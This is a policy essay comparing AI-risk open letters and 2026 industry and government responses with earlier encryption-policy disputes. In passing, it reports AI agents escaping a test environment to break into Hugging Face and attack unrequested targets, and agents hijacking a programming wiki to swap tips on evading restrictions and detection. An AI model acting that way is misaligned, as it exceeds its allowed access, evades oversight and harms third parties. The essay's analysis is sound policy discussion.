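In 2024 AI researchers took sides on a specific bill, California's SB 1047. It would have required developers who spent more than $100 million training a model to take precautions against it causing mass casualties or very costly damage, and to be able to shut it down. In August, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig wrote to the state's leaders that the bill was the bare minimum for effective regulation. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of frontier companies also wrote in support.

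Fei-Fei Li, the Stanford computer scientist who led the creation of ImageNet, argued in Fortune that the bill would hurt universities, small companies and open models. She objected that it could hold a developer responsible for what other people did with a modified copy of its model. Academics at the University of California and elsewhere signed a letter against the bill. LeCun and Ng also opposed it, and Ng wanted governments to regulate particular uses of AI instead of the underlying technology.

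Li did not oppose all regulation, and someone could share Hinton's fear of catastrophe and still accept Li's point about modified copies. The SB 1047 letters are therefore poor evidence of who believed AI could cause extinction. They do show that even experts who wanted some regulation could not agree on a bill that put modest duties on a few companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

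### The 2026 letter on open-weight models

Experts also disagree about whether publishing a model makes it safer. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. In July 2026 Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, came close to matching the best American models. Its release prompted American companies to defend open weights in a joint letter, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

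Only organisations signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), dated 24 July. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. They argued that open models made AI cheaper, increased competition and freed customers from dependence on one supplier. They conceded that developers lose control of weights after releasing them, but opposed a ban because defenders against AI-assisted hackers need equally capable models and outside researchers can find faults in models they can inspect. They also warned that a few closed models would become "single points of failure".

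Anthropic did not sign. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied three days later that it had never sought a ban, and that open models without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, competition and control. He doubted that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He wrote that a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defence would take years to produce. Anthropic wanted mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, and wanted each model's risk judged from its results.

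Some critics thought Anthropic was protecting its business. The Next Web quoted Kai-Fu Lee, who founded a Chinese company that makes open models, as saying the missing names were "far more interesting" than the signatures. Anthropic sells access to closed models, but Nvidia and the cloud companies that signed sell the hardware that open models run on. Amodei's past statements are better evidence than either side's interests. He had warned for years that a company cannot withdraw weights after publishing them.

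OpenAI, Google and Meta all signed the open-weight letter, and hundreds of their employees signed *Pacing the Frontier* within days. Defending open models is compatible with asking for tools to slow frontier development, as long as the published models are well behind the frontier. But if a frontier developer published its best model, a slowdown would be much harder to manage, because anyone with enough chips could keep improving it.

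### The agreement on pacing by late 2026

The chief scientists of the rival companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI and Thinking Machines signed *Pacing the Frontier*, agreeing that the world should have the option to slow AI development. Shengjia Zhao of Meta wrote that AI was progressing at a rate society "might not be ready for". Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, LeCun, had argued publicly against a pause.

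Company heads were more divided. Huamani (2026) set out their positions in September in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Mark Zuckerberg's position differed from the request his chief scientist had signed seven weeks earlier. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project was more in favour of stopping than any of them.

| Person | Position on the pace of AI development |
|---|---|
| Eli Lifland, AI Futures Project | Pause AI research and development as soon as possible, then negotiate an international slowdown |
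| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | Slow down in coordination with other companies and governments, without a pause |
| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Rapid progress, but slower than it could be |
| Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Agrees with Amodei's direction; wants an industry-funded body to set standards for testing |
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | Deliberate pacing, but not under the control of a handful of organisations |
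| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Each company sets its own pace and ensures its own safety |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | No new laws or regulations; market forces are enough |

People who support slowing down may still want very different amounts of it. Amodei later proposed keeping each significantly better model out of AI research for an initial 60 to 90 days. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, but he thinks the world needs many years. Nate Soares, who called the July statement "softpedaling", also thought the mainstream position was far too weak.

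People who agree that the danger is extreme also disagree about tactics. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes a split between those who work quietly inside companies and governments and those who want mass protest. Felix de Simone of the campaign group PauseAI US said that activists should never trust industry, while Anton Leicht feared that a broad movement would adopt bad proposals. Cathy Rogers, who studies social movements, thought climate campaigners could use many tactics because they shared the goal of limiting warming. Campaigners on AI have no such common goal, since they include screenwriters worried about their jobs and people opposing a local data centre.

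LeCun had not changed his mind. In October 2026 he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face because their test environment was "leaky and horribly designed". He said the agents were doing what people had asked them to do. This is a reasonable account of how the agents got out, but it is less reassuring than he suggests, because if leading developers cannot contain today's agents, they may not contain stronger ones either. LeCun had by then left Meta to start his own company, AMI Labs. Of the three researchers who shared the 2018 Turing Award for deep learning, only he is not deeply worried.

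### How officials choose their experts

When experts disagree, officials can cite whichever ones support what they already want to do. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the Hugging Face break-in the "responsibility of OpenAI management", which fits LeCun's view that better-run companies would prevent such incidents. Congressman Josh Gottheimer relied on the other side, citing the employees' warnings in *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026) to call for "clear, mandatory rules of the road", although the employees had asked only for help in developing tools. When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he announced that Li would help advise California on AI.

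Officials who wanted access to encrypted data could also look for sympathetic experts, and they found some in 1993 and 2018. But they needed a design from those experts as well as an opinion, because a government cannot order companies to install an access system until someone has designed one. Other cryptographers could then test the design in public. An official who wants to leave AI companies alone needs no design, so one respected scientist who thinks the danger is exaggerated may be enough.

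The ban on superintelligence demanded in October 2025 would stay in place while experts disagreed, because lifting it would require "broad scientific consensus" on safety, in the wording that the Center for AI Safety quoted. Today, such disagreement leaves companies free to continue their work.

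## How governments and industry answered

Cryptographers and AI researchers have received similar answers to their statements. Opponents denied the problem, questioned the experts' motives, told them to solve it themselves, altered the proposal, or pointed to foreign competitors. Cryptographers received these answers over about 30 years, while AI researchers received most of them within ten days in September 2026.

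### The exchange of September 2026

On Saturday 12 September, in the week Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei published his essay calling for slower development. He said he had changed his mind because AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, and because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

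He proposed three steps. First, each frontier company would give outside evaluators lasting access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes have. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made this difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, starting where their interests overlap, such as on a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic took the first step immediately and gave the evaluators the right to publish without its editorial control.

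Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the dangers of stronger ones. He argued that even an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the risk.

Sam Altman agreed the same day and said OpenAI would match the commitment, according to *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also backed the call and Elon Musk and Satya Nadella indicated agreement.

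President Trump had dismissed fears of extinction on 13 September, two days before the essay appeared. He told reporters in Ireland that guardrails were possible, but that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen". The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He also phoned Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, during a live event and called the warnings "a hoax". Vice President JD Vance was more cautious. He said that AI had obvious risks, but that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse" (ABC News, *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing*, 2026).

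On 15 September Amodei repeated his call at a conference in San Francisco, where Huang argued the opposite, advising "Run as fast as you can", according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026). Nvidia sells the chips that developers use for training, so a slowdown could reduce its sales.

### Denying the problem

In the encryption dispute, the government was the side predicting disaster. The FBI called its loss of access to evidence "going dark". Valerie Caproni, the bureau's chief lawyer, used the phrase before Congress in 2011, and James Comey, its director, gave a speech about the problem in October 2014. They argued that judges could still authorise a wiretap or search, but that companies increasingly could not carry out the order.

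Privacy experts replied that surveillance had never been easier. Peter Swire and Kenesa Ahmad (2011), in *'Going Dark' Versus a 'Golden Age for Surveillance'*, pointed out that police could now learn from people's phones where they had been, see whom they contacted, and search large databases about them. *Don't Panic* (2016), a report from Harvard's Berkman Center, added that many companies would keep reading their customers' data because they used it to sell advertising, and that household devices with microphones and cameras would create new evidence. Its supporters included Bruce Schneier, Susan Landau, and Matthew Olsen, a former director of the National Counterterrorism Center.

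The FBI's figures then proved unreliable. Its next director, Christopher Wray, said in January 2018 that the bureau had been unable to open 7,775 devices in the previous financial year. In May the bureau admitted counting some devices more than once, and the Washington Post reported that the true number was probably between 1,000 and 2,000. The bureau had also told a court in 2016 that it needed Apple's help to open the iPhone of a gunman who had attacked a workplace in San Bernardino, California, but it then bought a tool from someone else. The Justice Department's inspector general found that the FBI's technical units had communicated poorly, and that one contractor had been almost 90 percent of the way to a solution.

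These errors show that the bureau exaggerated the problem, but they don't show that it made the problem up. A thousand locked phones is still a large number, and call records don't include what people said.

In the AI dispute, the experts predict disaster and officials deny it. Trump told reporters that robots would not take over the world but gave no technical reason. David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers and was the White House's AI adviser until March, said "I think this is becoming a panic" in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

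Supporters of a slowdown replied by pointing to incidents such as the Hugging Face break-in. According to Nolan, earlier agents had also hijacked a German programming wiki, and OpenAI had kept quiet about it. The agents made more than 15,000 edits and used the site to exchange tips on evading restrictions and detection. These incidents show that AI agents do not always stay under control, but they are weak evidence that agents could take over the world.

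The administration had acted against Anthropic's two models in June because it feared that people could get around their cybersecurity safeguards. So it did accept that criminals or foreign states might misuse AI, a danger that is easier to believe in than a permanent loss of human control.

### Questioning motives

Software companies had a lot to gain from defeating the encryption controls of the 1990s. The Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, estimated in 1998 that the controls could cost the American economy $35 billion to $96 billion over five years. That year software and hardware companies were funding a campaign group called Americans for Computer Privacy. An official could reasonably suspect that the industry's concern for privacy was partly about protecting its exports.

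Officials questioned the activists' motives too. Stewart Baker, until recently the National Security Agency's chief lawyer, wrote in Wired in 1994 that opposition to Clipper was the revenge of people who had missed Woodstock because they had too much trigonometry homework. In the San Bernardino case, the Justice Department told the court that Apple's refusal appeared to rest on its "business model and public brand marketing strategy".

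Cryptographers could answer that their argument didn't depend on their motives, since anyone could repeat Matt Blaze's attack on the Clipper system. Apple had a commercial interest, but the access the FBI wanted would have been just as risky without it.

Critics made the same charge against the AI statements from the start. National Review's *AI Apocalypticism Is a Thinly Veiled Fund-Raising Pitch* noted that the pause letter called for new regulators and public money for AI safety research.

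The main charge against Amodei, Anthropic's chief, was regulatory capture, in which firms shape their own regulation to their advantage. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* drew a comparison with drug companies that design an approval process so costly that makers of cheap generic drugs can't enter the market. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei had complained in June that politics moved far too slowly for AI. He had also called for the federal government to be able to block frontier models that fail independent safety tests. An established company can absorb the cost of such tests more easily than a new one.

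Sacks made this charge on 13 September. He also said that victims of a major cyberattack could sue a company whose product had enabled it, and told the companies to stop pretending that their reasons for slowing down were "purely altruistic". Trump instead doubted that the request made business sense. He asked when industry leaders had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

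The president's point works against the charge of capture, since a rule that would bankrupt Anthropic can't also secure its profits. Both can hold only if the companies expect weak rules, or rules whose cost falls on somebody else. The text of a rule is therefore better evidence of capture than the character of its proposer. For example, a testing requirement that applies to every model burdens newcomers, whereas a very high spending threshold would limit the burden to the leading companies.

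Sacks said Amodei wanted "a DMV for AI", meaning a slow licensing office like those that issue American driving licences. According to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), Amodei replied in August that the effect of regulation "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tried "very hard" to propose rules that disadvantaged frontier companies.

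Some supporters of regulation also distrusted him. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. It had just had two consecutive profitable quarters and was telling investors about a potential market of $30 trillion. A slowdown that applied equally to everyone would help Anthropic keep its lead. Contrary to Sacks, Karpf concluded that the state should set the pace because the companies could not be trusted to.

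### Returning the burden

Officials often told cryptographers to try harder. Comey told a Senate committee in July 2015 that the scientists might be right, but that he was not ready to give up on a solution. That December Hillary Clinton, then running for president, suggested that government and industry start something like the Manhattan Project. In March 2018 Wray argued that a country able to develop driverless cars should surely be able to design devices that were secure but could be opened under a court order.

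Blaze answered such comparisons by saying that being able to put a man on the moon did not mean one could put a man on the sun. Engineers building a self-driving car don't have to stop it from working for other people, but exceptional access has to work for the police and fail for everyone who imitates them.

Some experts did try to meet the demand. Ray Ozzie's scheme for locked phones, for example, gave critics a real proposal to examine. But officials who offered no design of their own could treat any failure as a reason for the engineers to try again.

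In AI, officials told the companies to solve the problem by stopping. Sacks wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were the frontier, and that the easiest way to avoid superintelligence was "for you to agree not to build it", according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, made a similar argument on Fox News on 20 September. He said that a company that believed its technology was unsafe could simply stop and did not need anyone to force it, according to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *白宫反问AI公司* (2026).

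The companies reply that none of them can stop alone. Axios described their situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not cooperating, though both would be better off if both cooperated. The invented payoffs below illustrate this, with higher numbers being better.

| | Company B slows down | Company B races |
|---|---|---|
| Company A slows down | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
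| Company A races | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

If B slows down, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by slowing. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 1 by slowing. A does better by racing either way, and so does B, so both race and get 2 each when they could have had 3. Advice to stop voluntarily doesn't change these payoffs. An enforceable agreement would, but competitors who agree to limit what they produce risk breaking antitrust law, which is why Amodei asked for government help.

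Sacks refused this part of the request. He accused the companies of wanting antitrust law suspended so they could "form a cartel", and he objected to any approval process that would replace product liability, the law under which people can sue a manufacturer for harm. In the table, liability takes points away from a company that races. If the expected loss from lawsuits were more than 1 point, slowing down would be the better choice whatever the other company did.

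Liability has two weaknesses as a way to make AI safer. A court can order compensation only after the harm, and no more than the company can pay, so liability deters the largest disasters least. Someone must also trace the harm to a particular model. The EU will rely on liability more from 9 December 2026, when its rules start to treat standalone software as a product under strict liability. Victims will then not have to prove that the maker was careless.

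Kratsios and Sacks were still partly right, because companies can take some steps alone, as Anthropic did by letting evaluators in and OpenAI did by pausing parts of its work after the break-in. Altman conceded this on 13 September, when he said that OpenAI would welcome federal safety rules but did not need to wait for "an anti-trust exemption or legislation" to begin giving people confidence in its safety. But a company that stopped training altogether would achieve little once its nearest competitor caught up.

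### Changing the design or the subject

When one form of access became hard to defend, officials described another. In October 2017 Rod Rosenstein, the deputy attorney general, called for "responsible encryption", meaning strong encryption that still allowed access with a judge's approval. He said it already existed, and that nobody called it a back door when companies managed keys centrally to install software updates, scanned emails to choose advertisements, or helped people who forgot their laptop passwords.

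The examples were accurate, but most involved companies that could already read their customers' data. They did not show how to give police access to a message that the company could not read. In *The Risks of "Responsible Encryption"* (2018), the Stanford lawyer Riana Pfefferkorn argued that such a system would put users' security at risk and that serious criminals could switch to products without it.

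GCHQ made a more precise suggestion in 2018, that messaging companies silently add an officer to a conversation. Ian Levy and Crispin Robinson, two of the agency's technical directors, set it out in *Principles for a More Informed Exceptional Access Debate*. Critics called it the "ghost" proposal.

The proposal relies on how messaging apps find keys. When someone sends a message to a group, the app gets a list of members and their public keys from the company's server, then encrypts the message so that each member can read it. The company would add an officer's key to the list and change the app so that it did not announce the new member. This would not weaken the encryption itself. Levy and Robinson compared the method to the clips police once used to tap telephone lines.

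The proposal avoided some of the problems of key escrow, so cryptographers needed a new argument against it. Nobody would have to store a large collection of users' keys, and the officer could read only messages sent after joining, so forward secrecy would still protect older ones.

In May 2019, 23 civil society groups, seven companies and trade associations, and 17 security and policy experts replied in an *Open Letter to GCHQ*. Apple, Google, Microsoft and WhatsApp signed. The signatories argued that encryption protects a conversation only if people know who holds the keys, and that a company hiding a participant would have to deceive its users about this. Many apps let two people compare a code to confirm that nobody has substituted a key, so the app would have to falsify that check too. The code for hiding a participant would also have to be in the app on everyone's phone, where a hacker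 or a dishonest employee might use it against anyone.

Levy replied that the proposal was hypothetical and meant as a starting point for discussion. The letter showed that the method would damage authentication (knowing whom one is talking to) rather than secrecy, and that the damage would extend beyond the suspects. It didn't show that the method would fail technically.

Officials also changed which crimes they emphasized. In 2015 Comey's main example was the terrorist group Islamic State, which contacted recruits in public and then moved them to encrypted apps. In October 2019 ministers from the United States, Britain and Australia wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about Facebook's plan to encrypt its messages, and most of their examples concerned child abuse. They cited an estimate from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children that encryption would end 12 million reports a year.

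This change of subject also changed the technical request. Police investigating a terrorist usually know whose messages they want, but to find unknown abusers they want a company to check everyone's messages. Client-side scanning can do this on a large scale, while a ghost participant cannot. In *Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms* (2022), Levy and Robinson defended such scanning and wrote that they had found no reason why companies could not do it safely in many situations. To reduce the danger that a government would add political images to the list being scanned for, they suggested including an image only if several child-protection groups had separately listed it.

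Ross Anderson, a Cambridge security researcher who had co-written the main reports against key escrow and scanning, replied that October in *Chat Control or Child Protection?* He doubted that the software could do what its supporters expected. His deeper objection was that officials were looking at abuse from the point of view of intelligence agencies and software vendors. He argued that most violence against children needs local police, social workers and teachers, whom software can't replace. This was a view about social policy, on which he could claim about as much authority as Levy and Robinson.

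In AI, the companies themselves changed the request. The 2023 letter called for a pause, but Amodei said pacing did not mean "halting model training or technical progress", so company heads could agree with him without promising to stop anything.

### Pointing to a foreign rival

Opponents of encryption controls argued that foreign companies would sell whatever American ones could not. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States in 1999. In 2016, when Congress was again discussing government access to encrypted data, *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, by Schneier and two colleagues, listed 865 products, 546 of them from outside the United States. Criminals could therefore avoid an American rule by downloading a foreign app, and American companies would lose customers.

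The same reasoning works against the AI statements, because it favours those who oppose restrictions at home, as the cryptographers did and the AI signatories do not. National Review argued in 2023 that a pause would "unilaterally cede the field" to foreign companies and armies. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI wins", and wrote that only China was happy about the campaign against AI and data centres. In June, Sacks had put the American lead at only six to nine months, according to *Ex-White House 'AI czar' warns US could lose AI race to China* (Moriarty, 2026).

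If that estimate of the lead is correct and Chinese companies continue at the same speed whatever the Americans do, a complete American halt would use up the lead in six to nine months. If American companies slowed to half speed, China would gain half a month every month, so the lead would last 12 to 18 months. That is close to the extra year or two Amodei wants, but much shorter than the many years some of his critics think necessary.

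The AI Futures Project argues that an American slowdown would slow China too, and this argument counts against the second assumption. The encryption dispute had no equivalent, because by the 1990s foreign programmers could write strong encryption from published mathematics without copying American products.

Amodei himself had used the argument about China. His January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, said that if democratic countries slowed down, authoritarian ones "would simply keep going", and that he saw no way to convince them to stop. One objection in a LessWrong discussion of the passage, *Dario Amodei The Adolescence of Technology*, was that forecasting whether countries can cooperate seems about as hard as forecasting whether AI will be misaligned. By September Amodei still wanted democracies to stay ahead, but also to try to negotiate.

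In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that the United States could not simply stop while China continued, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger of a Chinese lead without demonstrating it. A slightly better model doesn't automatically give a country military dominance, which also depends on factories, energy, minerals and allies. If AI became powerful enough to outweigh these, Bauschard saw no reason to assume the United States would still control it.

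The administration still supported some cooperation. In the interview in which he told companies to stop by themselves, Kratsios also said that talks with China about avoiding shared risks were essential and could be productive. A person can therefore believe in the race and still support limited agreements, such as the ban on AI-designed biological weapons that Amodei proposed.

### Lobbying and election spending

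Industry has also responded with political spending. Leading the Future, a political committee whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched in August 2025. It supports candidates who want a single national policy on AI and opposes what it considers excessive state rules. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored a state law on frontier AI safety and was running for Congress.

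| Spender | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised in 2025 | Elect candidates who favour light national rules |
| Meta | $65 million planned for 2026 | Support candidates friendly to the AI industry in state elections |
| Anthropic | $20 million given in February 2026 | Fund Public First Action, a group that supports AI safeguards |

The two sums supporting lighter rules total about nine times Anthropic's donation, though Public First Action was also raising money from others. The companies spend separately on lobbying Congress and federal agencies. For 2025, Meta reported about $26 million, and Anthropic and OpenAI about $3 million each. Those totals cover all subjects, including, in Meta's case, issues such as social media and privacy.

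This spending makes it harder to describe the industry as simply asking for restraint. OpenAI endorsed its employees' statement on pacing in July 2026, while its president was among the main funders of a campaign against state AI laws. Someone who wants only federal rules could hold both positions, but until Congress passes a federal law, defeating state laws leaves companies with fewer rules. Anthropic's donation gives critics like Sacks another reason to suspect that the company is buying rules that suit it.

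In the encryption dispute, software companies lobbied for the result the cryptographers wanted, so a legislator who sided with the experts could also please a large industry. A legislator who votes to slow AI development may have the support of Anthropic and many scientists, but may also face an opponent funded with millions of dollars from other AI companies and their investors.

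## What changed in encryption policy

American cryptographers had most of the software industry on their side, and the US government gave up nearly every encryption plan they opposed. Britain and Australia passed laws despite similar objections, and the EU has been debating its own proposal since 2022. In many of these disputes, companies, judges or foreign governments wanted the same outcome as the cryptographers.

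### Clipper and Gore's letter, 1994

The January letter did not stop the Clinton administration from adopting Clipper's design as a federal standard, a decision it announced on 4 February 1994, ten days after the letter circulated. On 29 April, CPSR delivered its online petition to the White House with more than 47,000 signatures. According to CPSR's *Clipper Petition Delivered to White House* (1994), nearly a thousand of them came from government and military sites, and a Time/CNN poll had found that 80 percent of Americans opposed the plan. The administration still did not withdraw the plan.

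A bill from Maria Cantwell, a member of Congress from Washington state, the home of Microsoft, gave the critics more leverage. It would have let companies export ordinary software with strong encryption. The House Intelligence Committee had voted to replace it with a study, but the House was about to debate her proposal. On 20 July Vice President Al Gore wrote to her with an offer, and she withdrew the proposal. Weaver (1994), in *Clipper news*, forwarded Gore's letter to a programmers' mailing list with a commentary by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF).

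Gore wrote that Clipper was a standard for telephone communications, and that the administration would work with industry on a different system for computers. The new system would run in software, "would not rely upon a classified algorithm", and would be voluntary and exportable. Private companies could hold the keys. But it would still be an escrow system, which Gore called a very effective way to meet the country's goals.

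The EFF described this as a retreat, while Gore presented it as a restatement of what the standard already covered. Gore's description was literally correct, but the government had also been promoting a version of the chip for computers, the one Blaze tested, and Gore's letter removed the threat that the chip would take over the software market.

On the scale used here, the January letter counts as *text changed*, because two of Gore's promises addressed its complaints that the algorithm was secret and that the plan was voluntary only in name. Software companies, however, had similar complaints, and Gore mentioned "the concerns that industry has" but not the cryptographers or Blaze's discovery.

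The EFF credited its online supporters with a key role, perhaps "the key role", though it had reason to flatter them. It also listed causes unrelated to petitions. Other countries had refused to adopt Clipper, two senators had drafted a bill to withhold money from it, and someone had threatened a patent lawsuit. The list also included the flaw Blaze found, the only item that required a cryptographer.

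Few private customers bought Clipper devices, which were expensive and encrypted a call only if both people had one. The chip was defunct by about 1996 and has not been revived. It would probably have failed even without the letter, because using it was voluntary and few people wanted it.

### Export rules and key recovery, 1995 to 1998

Gore's letter moved the dispute from a chip to export licences. American companies could sell strong encryption at home, but they preferred to write one version of each product, so the export limit also weakened the encryption Americans used. The administration offered to raise the limit for companies that built police access into their products.

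| Date | What companies could export | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1990s | Mass-market software with 40-bit keys | Government review |
| 1995 proposal | Software with keys of up to 64 bits | Key escrow |
| October 1996 | Products with 56-bit keys, for two years | A commitment to develop key recovery |
| September 1998 | 56-bit products generally, and stronger ones for banks, insurers and some other businesses | One review; no promise of key recovery |
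| January 2000 | Products with keys of any length, for most buyers abroad | One review; a few countries excluded |

A 56-bit key is 65,536 times as hard to guess as a 40-bit key. In January 1996 seven experts, including Blaze, Diffie, Rivest and Schneier, published a report recommending keys of at least 75 bits for new commercial systems, and about 90 bits to keep data safe for 20 years. A year later a Berkeley graduate student, Ian Goldberg, used about 250 idle computers to find a 40-bit key in three and a half hours.

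The October 1996 rules adopted the 56-bit limit that the National Research Council's committee had recommended, but added the key recovery condition, which it had not. The text moved in the direction experts wanted, but it also shows how officials could quote a panel selectively.

In July 1998 the EFF showed how weak 56-bit encryption had become. Its machine, built for less than $250,000, found a key in 56 hours and could have tried every possible key in about nine days. The same machine would need billions of times the age of the universe to try every 128-bit key. In September 1998 the administration removed the key recovery condition from 56-bit exports. The timing suggests that officials saw little point in restricting a key length that a nonprofit could break, although companies had also been complaining that customers abroad did not want key recovery.

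### The 1997 report in Congress

*The Risks of Key Recovery* appeared in May 1997 but did not win Congress's support. A month later, the Senate Commerce Committee approved a bill by John McCain and Bob Kerrey that would have encouraged key recovery, partly by requiring it on networks built with federal money. Peter Neumann, who co-wrote the report, presented its argument to the Senate Judiciary Committee in July.

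In September, FBI director Louis Freeh then went further, telling a Senate subcommittee that encryption sold inside the United States should also let police read messages. The House Intelligence Committee agreed and rewrote an export bill to require this. The rewritten bill was the most serious attempt in the 1990s to restrict the encryption Americans could use within the country. Later that month, the House Commerce Committee rejected a similar amendment by roughly two votes to one and instead proposed a centre to help police deal with encryption.

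The report gave opponents in Congress a technical case to cite, and officials had trouble answering it. A February 1998 National Security Agency paper on threats to key recovery systems included dishonest recovery agents, a danger the cryptographers had also stressed. But the members who rejected the amendment had also heard from software companies, civil liberties groups and law professors. The report's grade is *cited*. It may have contributed to the Commerce Committee's vote, but nobody can separate its influence from the companies'.

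### The SAFE bill and the Bernstein case

The Intelligence Committee rewrote the Security and Freedom through Encryption Act (SAFE), a bill sponsored by Bob Goodlatte, a Virginia Republican. The original version would have guaranteed Americans the right to use any encryption, barred the government from requiring key escrow, and let companies export products comparable to those already sold abroad. The bill died when that Congress ended in 1998.

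Goodlatte reintroduced the bill in 1999, and more than 250 of the House's 435 members co-sponsored it. The armed services and intelligence committees again replaced its main provisions with language friendly to the administration, so the House would have had to choose between versions. The president could also have vetoed it. Still, with a majority of the House as sponsors, it was a much greater threat than Cantwell's bill had been.

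Meanwhile, a graduate student named Daniel Bernstein was challenging the export rules in court. He had written an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it, but the State Department told him he needed an arms export licence. In his 1995 lawsuit, which the EFF supported, he argued that source code is a form of speech and that requiring a licence to publish it was censorship in advance. A federal judge in San Francisco agreed, and on 6 May 1999 an appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one.

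In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew that judgment so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, and the government changed its rules before they did. The case did not strike down the export controls, but it gave the administration reason to expect that a court might do so, at least for published source code.

### Why the government relaxed the rules in 2000

On 16 September 1999 the White House announced that it would largely end the limits on encryption exports, and the new rules appeared on 14 January 2000. After one government review, companies could sell products with keys of any length to private buyers in almost every country. They could also sell ordinary retail products to foreign governments. People who published encryption source code freely only had to notify the authorities.

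Diffie and the mathematician Susan Landau gave the best-known account of the reasons for the change in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. They put much weight on Congress, where SAFE was moving towards a vote. If the administration changed its own regulations, it could decide the details and revise them later, which it could not do with a statute. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from the computer industry.

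Volunteers in many countries were also writing open-source software, whose code anyone can read and copy, and a licensing system designed for companies shipping boxed products could not easily control it. Meanwhile, the Pentagon had begun to buy more ordinary commercial software to save money. If companies could sell only weak encryption abroad, they had less reason to build strong encryption into the products the Pentagon bought. So part of the government, like the cryptographers, had come to want strong encryption in commercial products.

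According to the account, the rules still required more scrutiny of customised products for foreign governments, which interested the intelligence agencies more than consumer web browsers did. In the same September announcement, the White House asked for $80 million over four years for an FBI centre to help investigators with encrypted evidence.

Foreign competition, which opponents of encryption controls had long cited, strengthened the case for relaxing them. In January 1999 France, which had long had some of the strictest encryption rules in Europe, announced that it would allow 128-bit keys.

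Diffie and Landau emphasised Congress, industry and the Pentagon in their account. This makes it more believable, because Diffie had fought the controls for two decades and might have favoured the activists. The cryptographers' reports probably mattered more in defeating key recovery than in ending export controls, since companies could complain about lost sales on their own but needed experts to explain why a spare key was dangerous.

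The change meets the highest grade, *decision that lasted*, because no later administration has restored the old limits. But the government kept looking for ways around encryption. Documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 described a National Security Agency programme, costing about $250 million a year, to influence the design of commercial products and exploit their weaknesses. The cryptographers had won a public argument about what companies could sell, which gave them no say over secret work.

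### Obama's decision and the Burr–Feinstein bill

In October 2015, three months after *Keys Under Doormats*, FBI director James Comey told a Senate committee that the administration would not, for now, seek a law on access to encrypted data. The authors wanted this decision, and there is better evidence that they influenced it than there is for Clipper.

That September the Washington Post had reported on internal documents in which officials sketched four ways to get access, including a special physical port on phones and the use of software updates to install spyware. The officials thought each approach was feasible but had drawbacks. They did not want to propose any of them because they thought people would see it as a backdoor and the government would lose the cooperation it hoped for.

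The 2015 report had demanded a concrete design that outsiders could examine. The documents suggest that officials had some ideas but expected to suffer for publishing them. Opposition from cryptographers, companies and civil liberties groups had made this expectation reasonable. In May, about 140 companies, organisations and experts had written to President Obama asking him to reject any plan to weaken encryption.

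There were also diplomatic reasons. In March 2015 Obama had publicly criticised a Chinese draft law that would have made foreign companies hand over encryption keys, and an American law would have weakened that complaint.

Obama still disagreed with the cryptographers. In March 2016, during the dispute over the San Bernardino gunman's iPhone, he told an audience in Texas that an absolute position on encryption was wrong. His Justice Department had already gone to court to make Apple help unlock it. The administration's decision applied only to legislation, and it was willing to seek a similar result from a judge.

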